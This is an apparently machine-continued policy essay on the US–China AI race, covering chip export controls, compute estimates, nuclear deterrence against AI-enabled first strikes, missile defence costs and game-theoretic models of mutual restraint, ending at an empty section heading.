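American export controls cover chips, chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. CSIS argues that the controls target semiconductors only as a means of restricting advanced AI, which needs enormous amounts of compute.

The Biden administration introduced the main rules in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those chips. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for it, which in effect stopped sales. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The administration reversed that decision in the summer, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

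These reversals reflect two theories of the race. Biden's officials wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first, and chips were the easiest input to cut off. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, thought America wins when the rest of the world depends on its technology. He preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips because he thought a ban would push China to build its own.

The H200 decision could matter more than anything Huawei is doing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million of them would provide as much computing power as 37 sites the size of Horinger, or more than four times as much as all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026.

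There is good evidence that the controls have held back Chinese compute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's, the figure Anthropic cited, and think the controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up, including getting more memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make it. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three. Together, these estimates imply a computing gap of about 100 times (11 × 9) in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese memory.

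Chinese developers also act as though American chips are better and scarce. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Some appear to get them through smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on chips at $40,000 each, it bought about 80,000, roughly as many as at Horinger.

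The evidence that controls have spurred the Chinese chip industry is weaker but growing. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, but Huawei sells chips and so has an interest in saying this. More persuasively, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably helped the industry more by bringing Huawei customers than by changing Beijing's ambitions. Companies that would have bought from Nvidia now have to help Huawei improve its products.

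It is much harder to tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese models, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The lag on release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with controls in force throughout. Supporters can answer that smuggling, rented chips and distillation explain this, and that China might have caught up completely without controls. Critics can answer that scarcity led Chinese developers to become efficient. Still, a wide gap in compute can coexist with a narrow gap in models, so restricting China's compute further does not reliably widen the gap in models.

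### Scharre's arms-race test, updated

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military AI spending was too small for an arms race. The Pentagon's AI request has since grown from $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year before inflation, well above Wallace's threshold of 10 percent.

But Wallace's test applies to a country's total military spending. AI spending would have to increase by $35 billion in one year to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent. That increase is 19 times the entire AI request for 2024. Military AI spending may well be far higher now, after Hegseth's AI strategy and the announcement of AI Force. It would still have to grow by tens of billions of dollars every year to change Scharre's answer, and China would have to be doing something similar.

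Private investment looks much more like a race, since in 2025 it grew by 160 percent in the United States and by 32 percent in China. But Wallace required the growth to come from military competition rather than domestic forces, and people who invest in OpenAI are mostly hoping for profits. That is a better reason to exclude private investment than the one Scharre gave.

Scharre still thought competition could be dangerous. Armed forces can cut corners merely because they believe they are in a hurry. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under deadline pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. No rival was close to building a similar aircraft, so this kind of haste can happen without an arms race.

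### Who promotes the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, and three co-authors have traced how technology companies use the race with China to get what they want from Washington. One of the co-authors described their research in an article for Transformer, with examples going back to 2017. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies.

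The argument has since become routine. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done.

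The companies disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic says it requires stricter chip controls, while Nvidia says it requires selling more chips. Because these policies are opposed and each suits the business of the company proposing it, officials have good reason to discount what companies tell them about the race.

Companies have an interest in exaggerating how close China is, but they are right that Chinese models are only months behind. The figures do not support the idea that China is outspending the United States or has nearly as much compute. Companies exaggerate most about the inputs they want the government to subsidise.

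Transformer has interests too, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. But Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded work at RAND and another research centre that the article credits with shaping Biden's export controls, so the article is criticising some of the organisations its funder has supported.

### What China is after

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Chinese policy documents offer some support for his view. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development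 paths for general artificial intelligence". The state has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which it would probably need to do if it were rushing to build AGI.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are pursuing different goals, namely efficiency, widespread use, and AI in physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to the constraints on Chinese industry and the government's own priorities. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips has little choice but to pursue efficiency. Chinese technology leaders were playing down their prospects in January, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

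These documents are weaker evidence than they seem. The American government has not pooled the country's compute either, and Congress has not funded the Manhattan Project that its advisory commission proposed. Private companies are doing the racing in the United States, so the better comparison is with private companies in China. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion at a time when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Having less money limits what Zhipu can do, but it isn't evidence that Zhipu doesn't want AGI.

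The Chinese government does care about leading in AI. Its 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the amount of money in its guidance funds suggests it is not content to follow. Most likely, Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier while their government cares more about putting AI to use. That would keep Chinese models close to American ones even if the government has not decided to race for superintelligence. It could still decide to do so later, and it would start from a strong position.

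Some prominent Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models bigger will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, American analysts who count chips are measuring the wrong thing, and China may be better placed than its tenth of the world's compute suggests, because it installs most of the world's industrial robots.

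## Whether a lead in AI stops mattering at some point

McNamara could stop at 400 delivered warheads because more would have done little extra damage, enough American weapons would survive a Soviet attack, and Soviet defences could not stop them. A sufficiency standard for AI depends on similar conditions. If every improvement in AI is as valuable as the last, or if better AI could find American submarines or shoot down American missiles, the United States cannot safely stop at any level while China continues.

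### Fixed and moving requirements

When a task has a fixed requirement, extra AI capability loses value once that requirement is met. The Pentagon, for example, wants AI to predict when aircraft parts will fail. Once a model predicts nearly all of these failures early enough for mechanics to act, a better model adds little. Chinese advances in AI don't raise this requirement, because they don't affect how fast American parts wear out.

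In cyber defence, the level of AI a defender needs rises with the attacker's ability. A power company that has fixed every flaw its attackers' current model can find is exposed again when they get a better model.

The level of AI that is sufficient for a task can also rise if China adapts. A model that recognises every Chinese missile launcher in satellite photographs is good enough until China starts building decoys.

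In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon says that AI good enough to transform hacking would presumably transform defence against it too, so he cannot tell which side would gain if both had it. He thinks widespread hacking might discourage war slightly, because generals who suspected an enemy was inside their systems would be less confident about starting a complex operation. But if only one country could clear intruders from its own networks and disable its enemy's, he thinks it might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time.

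### The same lag can hide a larger gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose China always stays three months behind. At 14 points a year, that lag is a gap of 3.5 points. If progress became three times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 10.5 points, and China would have to cut its lag to one month to keep the gap at 3.5 points.

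AI that speeds up AI research could cause such a change. Suppose progress triples in any country whose models reach a certain level, and American developers reach it first. Over the next three months, they gain 10.5 points while Chinese developers gain 3.5. China then reaches the same level and speeds up too. The gap in points is now three times as large, although China has stayed three months behind throughout.

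If American developers were three months ahead of China when they reached a limit that nobody could pass, China would catch up three months later. The American lead would then stop mattering, unless the United States had already used it to do something irreversible.

China might not speed up as much, though. It has about a seventh of America's compute, and AI systems doing research need compute both to think and to run experiments. If Chinese progress only doubled while American progress tripled, the gap would grow from 10.5 points to 24.5 over the following year, and the lag would grow from three months to seven.

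These figures show why a steady lag is not reassuring by itself, though they don't measure how dangerous any particular gap would be, because a point on the index has no fixed military value. Delaney similarly argues that the United States would not gain supremacy by crossing any threshold for superintelligence a week before China, and that its advantage would depend on how much more its AI can do.

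### Could a disarming strike work?

Nuclear retaliation is the best candidate for a task with a fixed requirement, provided AI cannot destroy the forces that would carry it out. Fearon complains that people debating this often make up the rules as they go, like players of the comic-strip game Calvinball. If AI can do anything physics allows, no policy protects against it. Racing to get it first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

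He therefore looks for things that even superintelligence could not do. It could not predict which way an army would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. It also could not predict with certainty whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many hidden interactions. The success of a strike meant to disarm a nuclear power would be similarly uncertain, because thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work correctly on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the strike.

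A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how confident an attacker would need to be. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of making the strike. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 50 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth 102 to justify a strike, which is more than the attacker would lose if the strike failed. At 90 percent it has to be worth about 12, and at 99 percent only about 2. Deterrence is therefore strong while an attacker seriously doubts a strike would succeed, and it weakens quickly as those doubts disappear.

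An attacker that has to destroy many targets will find it hard to be highly confident of success. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten is about 90 percent. At 95 percent each, the chance falls to about 60 percent. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would probably deny the attacker any real victory. These calculations assume that the chance of destroying each submarine is independent of the others. A new sensor that worked at all might find every submarine at once, so the attacker's true odds could be better.

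*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this stand-off with a race to AGI, where it finds that no second strike is credible because the first country to reach AGI dominates the other in every domain. But the paper assumes this dominance, which is the point in dispute. If the second country's nuclear forces survive, it can still retaliate, so the leader doesn't dominate it in every domain.

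### Finding submarines

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming strikes have so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford several huge projects at once.

To find submarines, it could launch a large constellation of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Other satellites would use pulses of light, which Pimpale says can detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, since satellites would detect it only from time to time.

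Submarine specialists are more sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found a real but gradual improvement only from using AI to process sounds from underwater microphones. Stefanick (2025) expects protection to improve faster than the threats, partly because a navy can use the same technologies to guard its own submarines.

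ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) had already forecast the opposite, concluding that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to disappear within about 30 years. China is trying to bring this about. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe the five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that it is building across the western Pacific. The network is a serious problem for American submarines that have to operate near China, but a smaller one for those carrying nuclear missiles, which, as Winter-Levy points out, can sail directly from both American coasts into tens of millions of square miles of open ocean.

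Winter-Levy lists cheap ways to confuse a search, such as jamming signals or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon repeats a colleague's suggestion that the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior if they could no longer hide in the oceans.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible. This suggests that a temporary lead in detection can worry a rival for years without leaving it defenceless.

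### Launchers on land and command systems

AI looks more dangerous to missiles on trucks. States already have many photographs of these launchers and more satellite data than their analysts can read, and AI is good at the pattern recognition needed to spot them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, suggests low-tech countermeasures such as dummy vehicles and netting over roads. China and Russia rely on mobile launchers and the United States has none, so in this respect an American lead in AI threatens China's deterrent more than a Chinese lead would threaten America's.

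An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken such networks, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a test might look like the start of a war. Even blocking the order might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

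*Against racing to AGI* adds that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts or even nuclear weapons very quickly, without crossing an obvious nuclear line. That is a reason to spread out command posts and keep older systems that work without computers, and none of these measures requires a better AI model than China's.

### Is there time to respond?

Most of the case that a weaker country's retaliatory forces would survive assumes that the country can respond in time. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly accelerates science, an adversary may find ways to defeat such a submarine faster than the United States can modify it. The paper argues that constant innovation could probably preserve America's ability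 to retaliate, but might start a destabilising arms race.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a lagging country time to build more resilient forces, and that without an AI base comparable to the leader's, the country will not build them fast enough. If so, keeping a sufficient nuclear deterrent would eventually require the United States to stay near the frontier in AI.

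But the attacker also needs time to design the satellites and drones, build and launch tens of thousands of them, and train people to use them together. Its rival would see much of this happening and could respond with netting and decoys within weeks, long before it could build a new submarine. Lalwani accepts that a very fast jump in AI capability could change this. If the lead is a few months and AI advances at anything like today's pace, the argument that the rival's forces would survive is much stronger than the argument that they wouldn't.

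Pimpale's main idea for the lagging country is to build more launchers and submarines, but he expects this to fail eventually because the leader could counter each new weapon for less than it cost to build. Fearon agrees that AI could make a first strike somewhat more promising if the other side's forces stayed the same. He expects states to respond by moving, hiding or enlarging their arsenals, and warns that this would be costly and could be dangerous.

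Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. An American lead that made China doubt this ability could therefore make the United States less safe, even if China could in fact still retaliate.

### Could AI perfect missile defence?

Missile defence is expensive because attackers can usually add missiles or decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, defence would be cheaper than attack.

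But that is a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, not counting any decoys the attacker might add.

Even a tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. At two American launch companies, research and development took up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 percent. Production made up the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that many components are overpriced for similar reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. It is less clear that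 the cost of rockets and fuel could fall as much.

The current American missile defence programme shows how far the price would have to fall. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks from Russia and China, which he later named Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly like the one he described would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains that most of the money would go on interceptors in orbit, which have to reach a missile in the first three to five minutes of its flight. Engaging ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 satellites, costing about $720 billion. Each satellite would last five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly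 1,600 a year.

That comes to $72 billion for each missile in the group. If AI made the constellation ten times cheaper, the figure would still be $7.2 billion, far more than another missile costs. If the number of satellites grew in proportion to the attack, stopping 100 missiles would take 78,000 satellites. Defense One (2026) similarly reports that a defence against any number of missiles from anywhere would need tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites.

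CBO did not expect the system it costed to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The Pentagon has also narrowed its aims. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it was prioritising defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He expects to finish a first stage in 2028 and a second, with more advanced technology, in 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

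Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders want AI in Golden Dome's command system. But faster decisions don't put more interceptors within range of a missile. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) calculated how large a constellation would be needed against different adversaries' missile threats. How much defence is enough therefore depends on the rival's arsenal, just as it did when American planners wanted to destroy Soviet silos.

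Pimpale's argument is stronger when he combines defence with a first strike, because the interceptors would then have to stop only the missiles that survived. A constellation that could stop ten missiles would be useless against a full attack but might stop a few surviving missiles. It would still be inadequate if a single submarine escaped, because missile submarines typically carry a dozen or more.

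Nuclear powers could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. He admits that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat these methods, but adds that such a world might have several problems more urgent than nuclear deterrence.

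### What nuclear deterrence leaves unprotected

If China and the United States can each still retaliate after a nuclear attack, AI cannot easily give either the power to conquer the other. Fearon, like Jervis, thinks that in a crisis between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail over the stronger side. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by either.

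Secure retaliation protects only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. Better AI could still decide a fight over territory that matters less to one side, as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it to take Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon's most worrying example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins with AI-guided strikes on American forces in the region. He thinks the methods that protect nuclear weapons, such as moving and hiding them, can also make these forces much harder to hit. He also expects AI to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors watch them. Even so, the United States would have to keep adjusting its forces to China's, so secure retaliation does not remove the case for matching China in AI for conventional war.

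Some dangers have little to do with which country leads. Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons than about a sudden Chinese advantage. A better American model might help develop vaccines, but a lead over China would not stop a terrorist from using a model that was already good enough to help make such a weapon. He thinks the two governments may therefore share an interest in keeping such abilities from spreading.

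### The steps to a decisive strategic advantage

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the argument for racing towards a decisive strategic advantage into four claims:

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage | Plausible, since Fearon's limits make it harder but don't rule it out |
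| It would be good for the United States to have that advantage | A political judgment, which depends on who would control the AI |
| The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment | Weak overall, though AI is already speeding up AI research |
| Racing is the best policy even after rivals react | Unproven, since it depends on the previous claim and on China's response |

Mateusz concentrates on whether the United States can get there soon. That requires AI to accelerate AI research. The leader then has to keep or widen its lead as this happens, turn that lead into weapons and industry, and overcome its rivals' nuclear forces.

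There is good evidence only for the acceleration in AI progress. Mateusz doubted that AI would soon improve itself fast enough, but Amodei's account of AI systems helping to build their successors has since made that doubt harder to defend. Nobody knows how far this process can go. Delaney thinks chip production and algorithms could improve by many orders of magnitude, which would leave time for a small lead to grow. But a shortage of chips could hold progress back, as could experiments that take months however clever the researcher is.

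The evidence that a lead would widen is mixed. Measured lags have stayed at a matter of months, but the illustration with the Epoch index shows that the gap could still grow. The claim that a lead would quickly turn into military power has less support. Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm needs factories, then thousands of decisions by people who disagree about costs and priorities. The claim that a lead would let a country overcome nuclear retaliation has the least support.

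Mateusz also argues that a great advantage in power often fails to bring control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get the political result it wanted. These examples are less comforting than he suggests, because American forces removed the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks. A Chinese leader who feared the same fate would not care that the occupation later went badly. A better reason to think China would fare differently is that it has a nuclear deterrent, which those governments lacked.

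His stronger historical argument is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s to preserve its nuclear lead, or North Korea in the early 2000s to prevent it from getting the bomb. He asks what the United States would do with a large but not decisive lead in AI if it was unwilling to attack a rival about to catch up. Anthropic answers that the lead would deter aggression and give democracies time to write the rules, but these are much smaller benefits than permanent supremacy.

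Delaney adds that using even a decisive advantage might bring heavy losses. A country could be nearly certain of winning and still lose several cities if a few enemy warheads survived. He reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a position in which a country could get its way with negligible losses. Supporters of racing often seem to assume an overwhelming advantage, although their arguments support at most a decisive one.

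### Copying, espionage and open release

A country that is behind in AI can copy the leader. Chinese developers can learn from published research, train on an American model's answers, or steal the model itself. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to be "fast followers", letting the Americans do the expensive pioneering, obtaining the results through espionage, and hoping to put the technology to better use. Under that policy, sabotaging American AI would harm China too. Delaney likewise argues that if the country behind can keep stealing models while AI is improving itself, a large lead may never develop.

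When a company publishes a model's weights, companies in any country can download them. American companies can download a Chinese model's weights the day they are published, so a Chinese lead in open models would give China little that others lacked.

But these forces may weaken as leads become more valuable. Rivals can train on a model's answers only if its developer lets them use it. A company whose best model was doing the company's AI research might keep that model private, as Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from general release. It would also have good reason to improve its security. Even a stolen model needs chips to run on, and Delaney notes that China might be uncompetitive even if it had the same models, because it has less compute.

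The United States therefore can't assume that copying will close every gap, whichever country is ahead. But it has more chips than China, so if it fell a few months behind, it could probably catch up more easily than China can now.

### Adoption and economic power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that technological revolutions change the balance of economic power mainly through adoption. He thinks general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity only after spreading through many ordinary industries, and that the countries that benefit most are those that train many engineers to adapt them. He therefore disputes the common view that a country rises by inventing and dominating the most important new industries.

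One of Ding's main examples is the second industrial revolution, in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Germany was strong in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to American manufacturers adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. Later in the 20th century, Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding points to America's wider use of computers as a reason.

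If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in frontier models will have little effect on national wealth. The United States would gain more from teaching people in hospitals, factories and government offices to use existing models well. But settling for a sufficient level could still hurt the economy, because adoption also has no obvious ceiling, and a country that adopted AI much more slowly than China for 20 years would fall behind.

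Ding's theory is weakest for AI that could manage its own adoption. Fearon's argument about organisations limits this exception, because people would still have to agree on who would lose their jobs and who would pay for the new machines. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so will depend more on the country's politics than on its AI models.

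## Whether restraint would be returned and could be checked

If a lead in AI may go on mattering indefinitely, the United States can hold back safely only if China does too. Two simple games show what that would take. Suppose that the United States and China each choose either to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country and mutual racing is worth 2. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The last number is what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back:

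| American choice | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |

If winning alone is worth 5, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing, whatever China does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if China holds back and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 4.

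If winning alone is worth only 3, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. If the chance that China holds back is p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above two thirds. If the American government put the chance at 60 percent, restraint would be worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it would still race even though it thought China would probably hold back.

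Inspections can help in both games. In the trust dilemma, they have to make each government at least two-thirds confident in the other, and in the prisoner's dilemma, they have to make cheating worth less than restraint. Suppose a country has a chance d of catching its rival's cheating early enough to start racing too. A rival caught in time gets 2 instead of 5, so cheating is worth 5 − 3d on average. That is less than the 4 from mutual restraint if d is more than one third, so inspections can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma without catching every violation.

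### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept, as supporters of racing do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. On those assumptions, they think winning would be worth very little. A rival that saw defeat coming might attack first. An AI that could overpower any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

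The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing while the rival holds back, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the rival races. (Its table swaps the 2 and the 0.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds one in nine, so the two governments would need very little trust in each other.

That result depends on the low value of winning alone. A president who believed that American engineers could control superintelligence, and that an American government would use it well, might value winning at 12 instead of 2. The same game would then be a prisoner's dilemma. A cautious government could also end up racing. In an example from the paper, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that China will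 build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control, so they build it. An agreement would change their decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that either game is possible, despite their title. In their model, exactly one country develops AGI. It gets A, and the other country gets a smaller benefit, B. If both develop AI at the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x. Speeding up by either country also costs both of them c, which stands for dangers such as war or losing control of AI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

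(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the gain in the chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Speeding up alone then raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 8 more than not being first, so the expected gain is 2. If c is 1, each country speeds up whatever the other does. If c is 3, neither wants to speed up unless the other does, and the game is a trust dilemma (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game).

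They assume that both governments agree on these values, which is unlikely. If American officials put c at 1 and Chinese officials put it at 3, the Americans will speed up, and the Chinese will then do better by speeding up too. Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe the danger is large, and each to know that the other believes it.

Countries that choose repeatedly have another reason to hold back, because each can punish the other's cheating by racing later. But in this model the game ends when AGI arrives, so the threat weakens as AGI gets closer. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the two countries can expect about ten rounds, but at 50 percent they can expect only two. The acceleration that Amodei describes would therefore weaken one of the main incentives for restraint. In Philip Root's later models for RAND, however, repeated play made competition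 worse, as did new "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Root found possible conditions for cooperation only when he added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI.

The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) argues that neither deterrence nor trust can stop the race. A nuclear attacker had to expect retaliation, but the essay claims that the first country with AGI could lock its rival out of the rival's own networks before the rival knew it had lost. The essay also describes a "suicide region", in which both governments might release technology they know is unsafe because each is more afraid of coming second.

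*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the choice between releasing AGI first and waiting. Suppose that releasing AGI costs I and has a chance π of going well. If it goes well, the country that released it wins a prize worth V. If it goes badly, every country suffers damage D. A country that goes first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. If it waits, its rival goes first, and the waiting country can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected damage is the same either way, so going first is better whenever V is more than I/π. With π at 50 percent and I at 1, any prize above 2 is enough, whether D is 100 or a million. With D at 100, a country that could instead call off the whole race would go ahead only for a prize above 102.

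The damage cancels out only because the model assumes that if the first country waits, the rival will immediately release AGI with the same risk. In the two games, this means there is no chance that the rival holds back, so racing is the better choice in both. The Lowy essay therefore describes what happens once governments have given up on restraint, but it doesn't show that they have to give up. Its assumption that the rival won't wait is also why it reaches the opposite conclusion from Katzke and Futerman, although they too assume that the winner would dominate the loser. That shared assumption is doubtful if the loser's nuclear forces would survive.

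*Strategic Preemption* proposes that the winner share the prize. In its model, with the same numbers, the loser would need a guarantee of about 49.5 percent of the prize. But if the winner were as dominant as the model assumes, nobody could force it to share.

### Does a close race make a truce more sensible?

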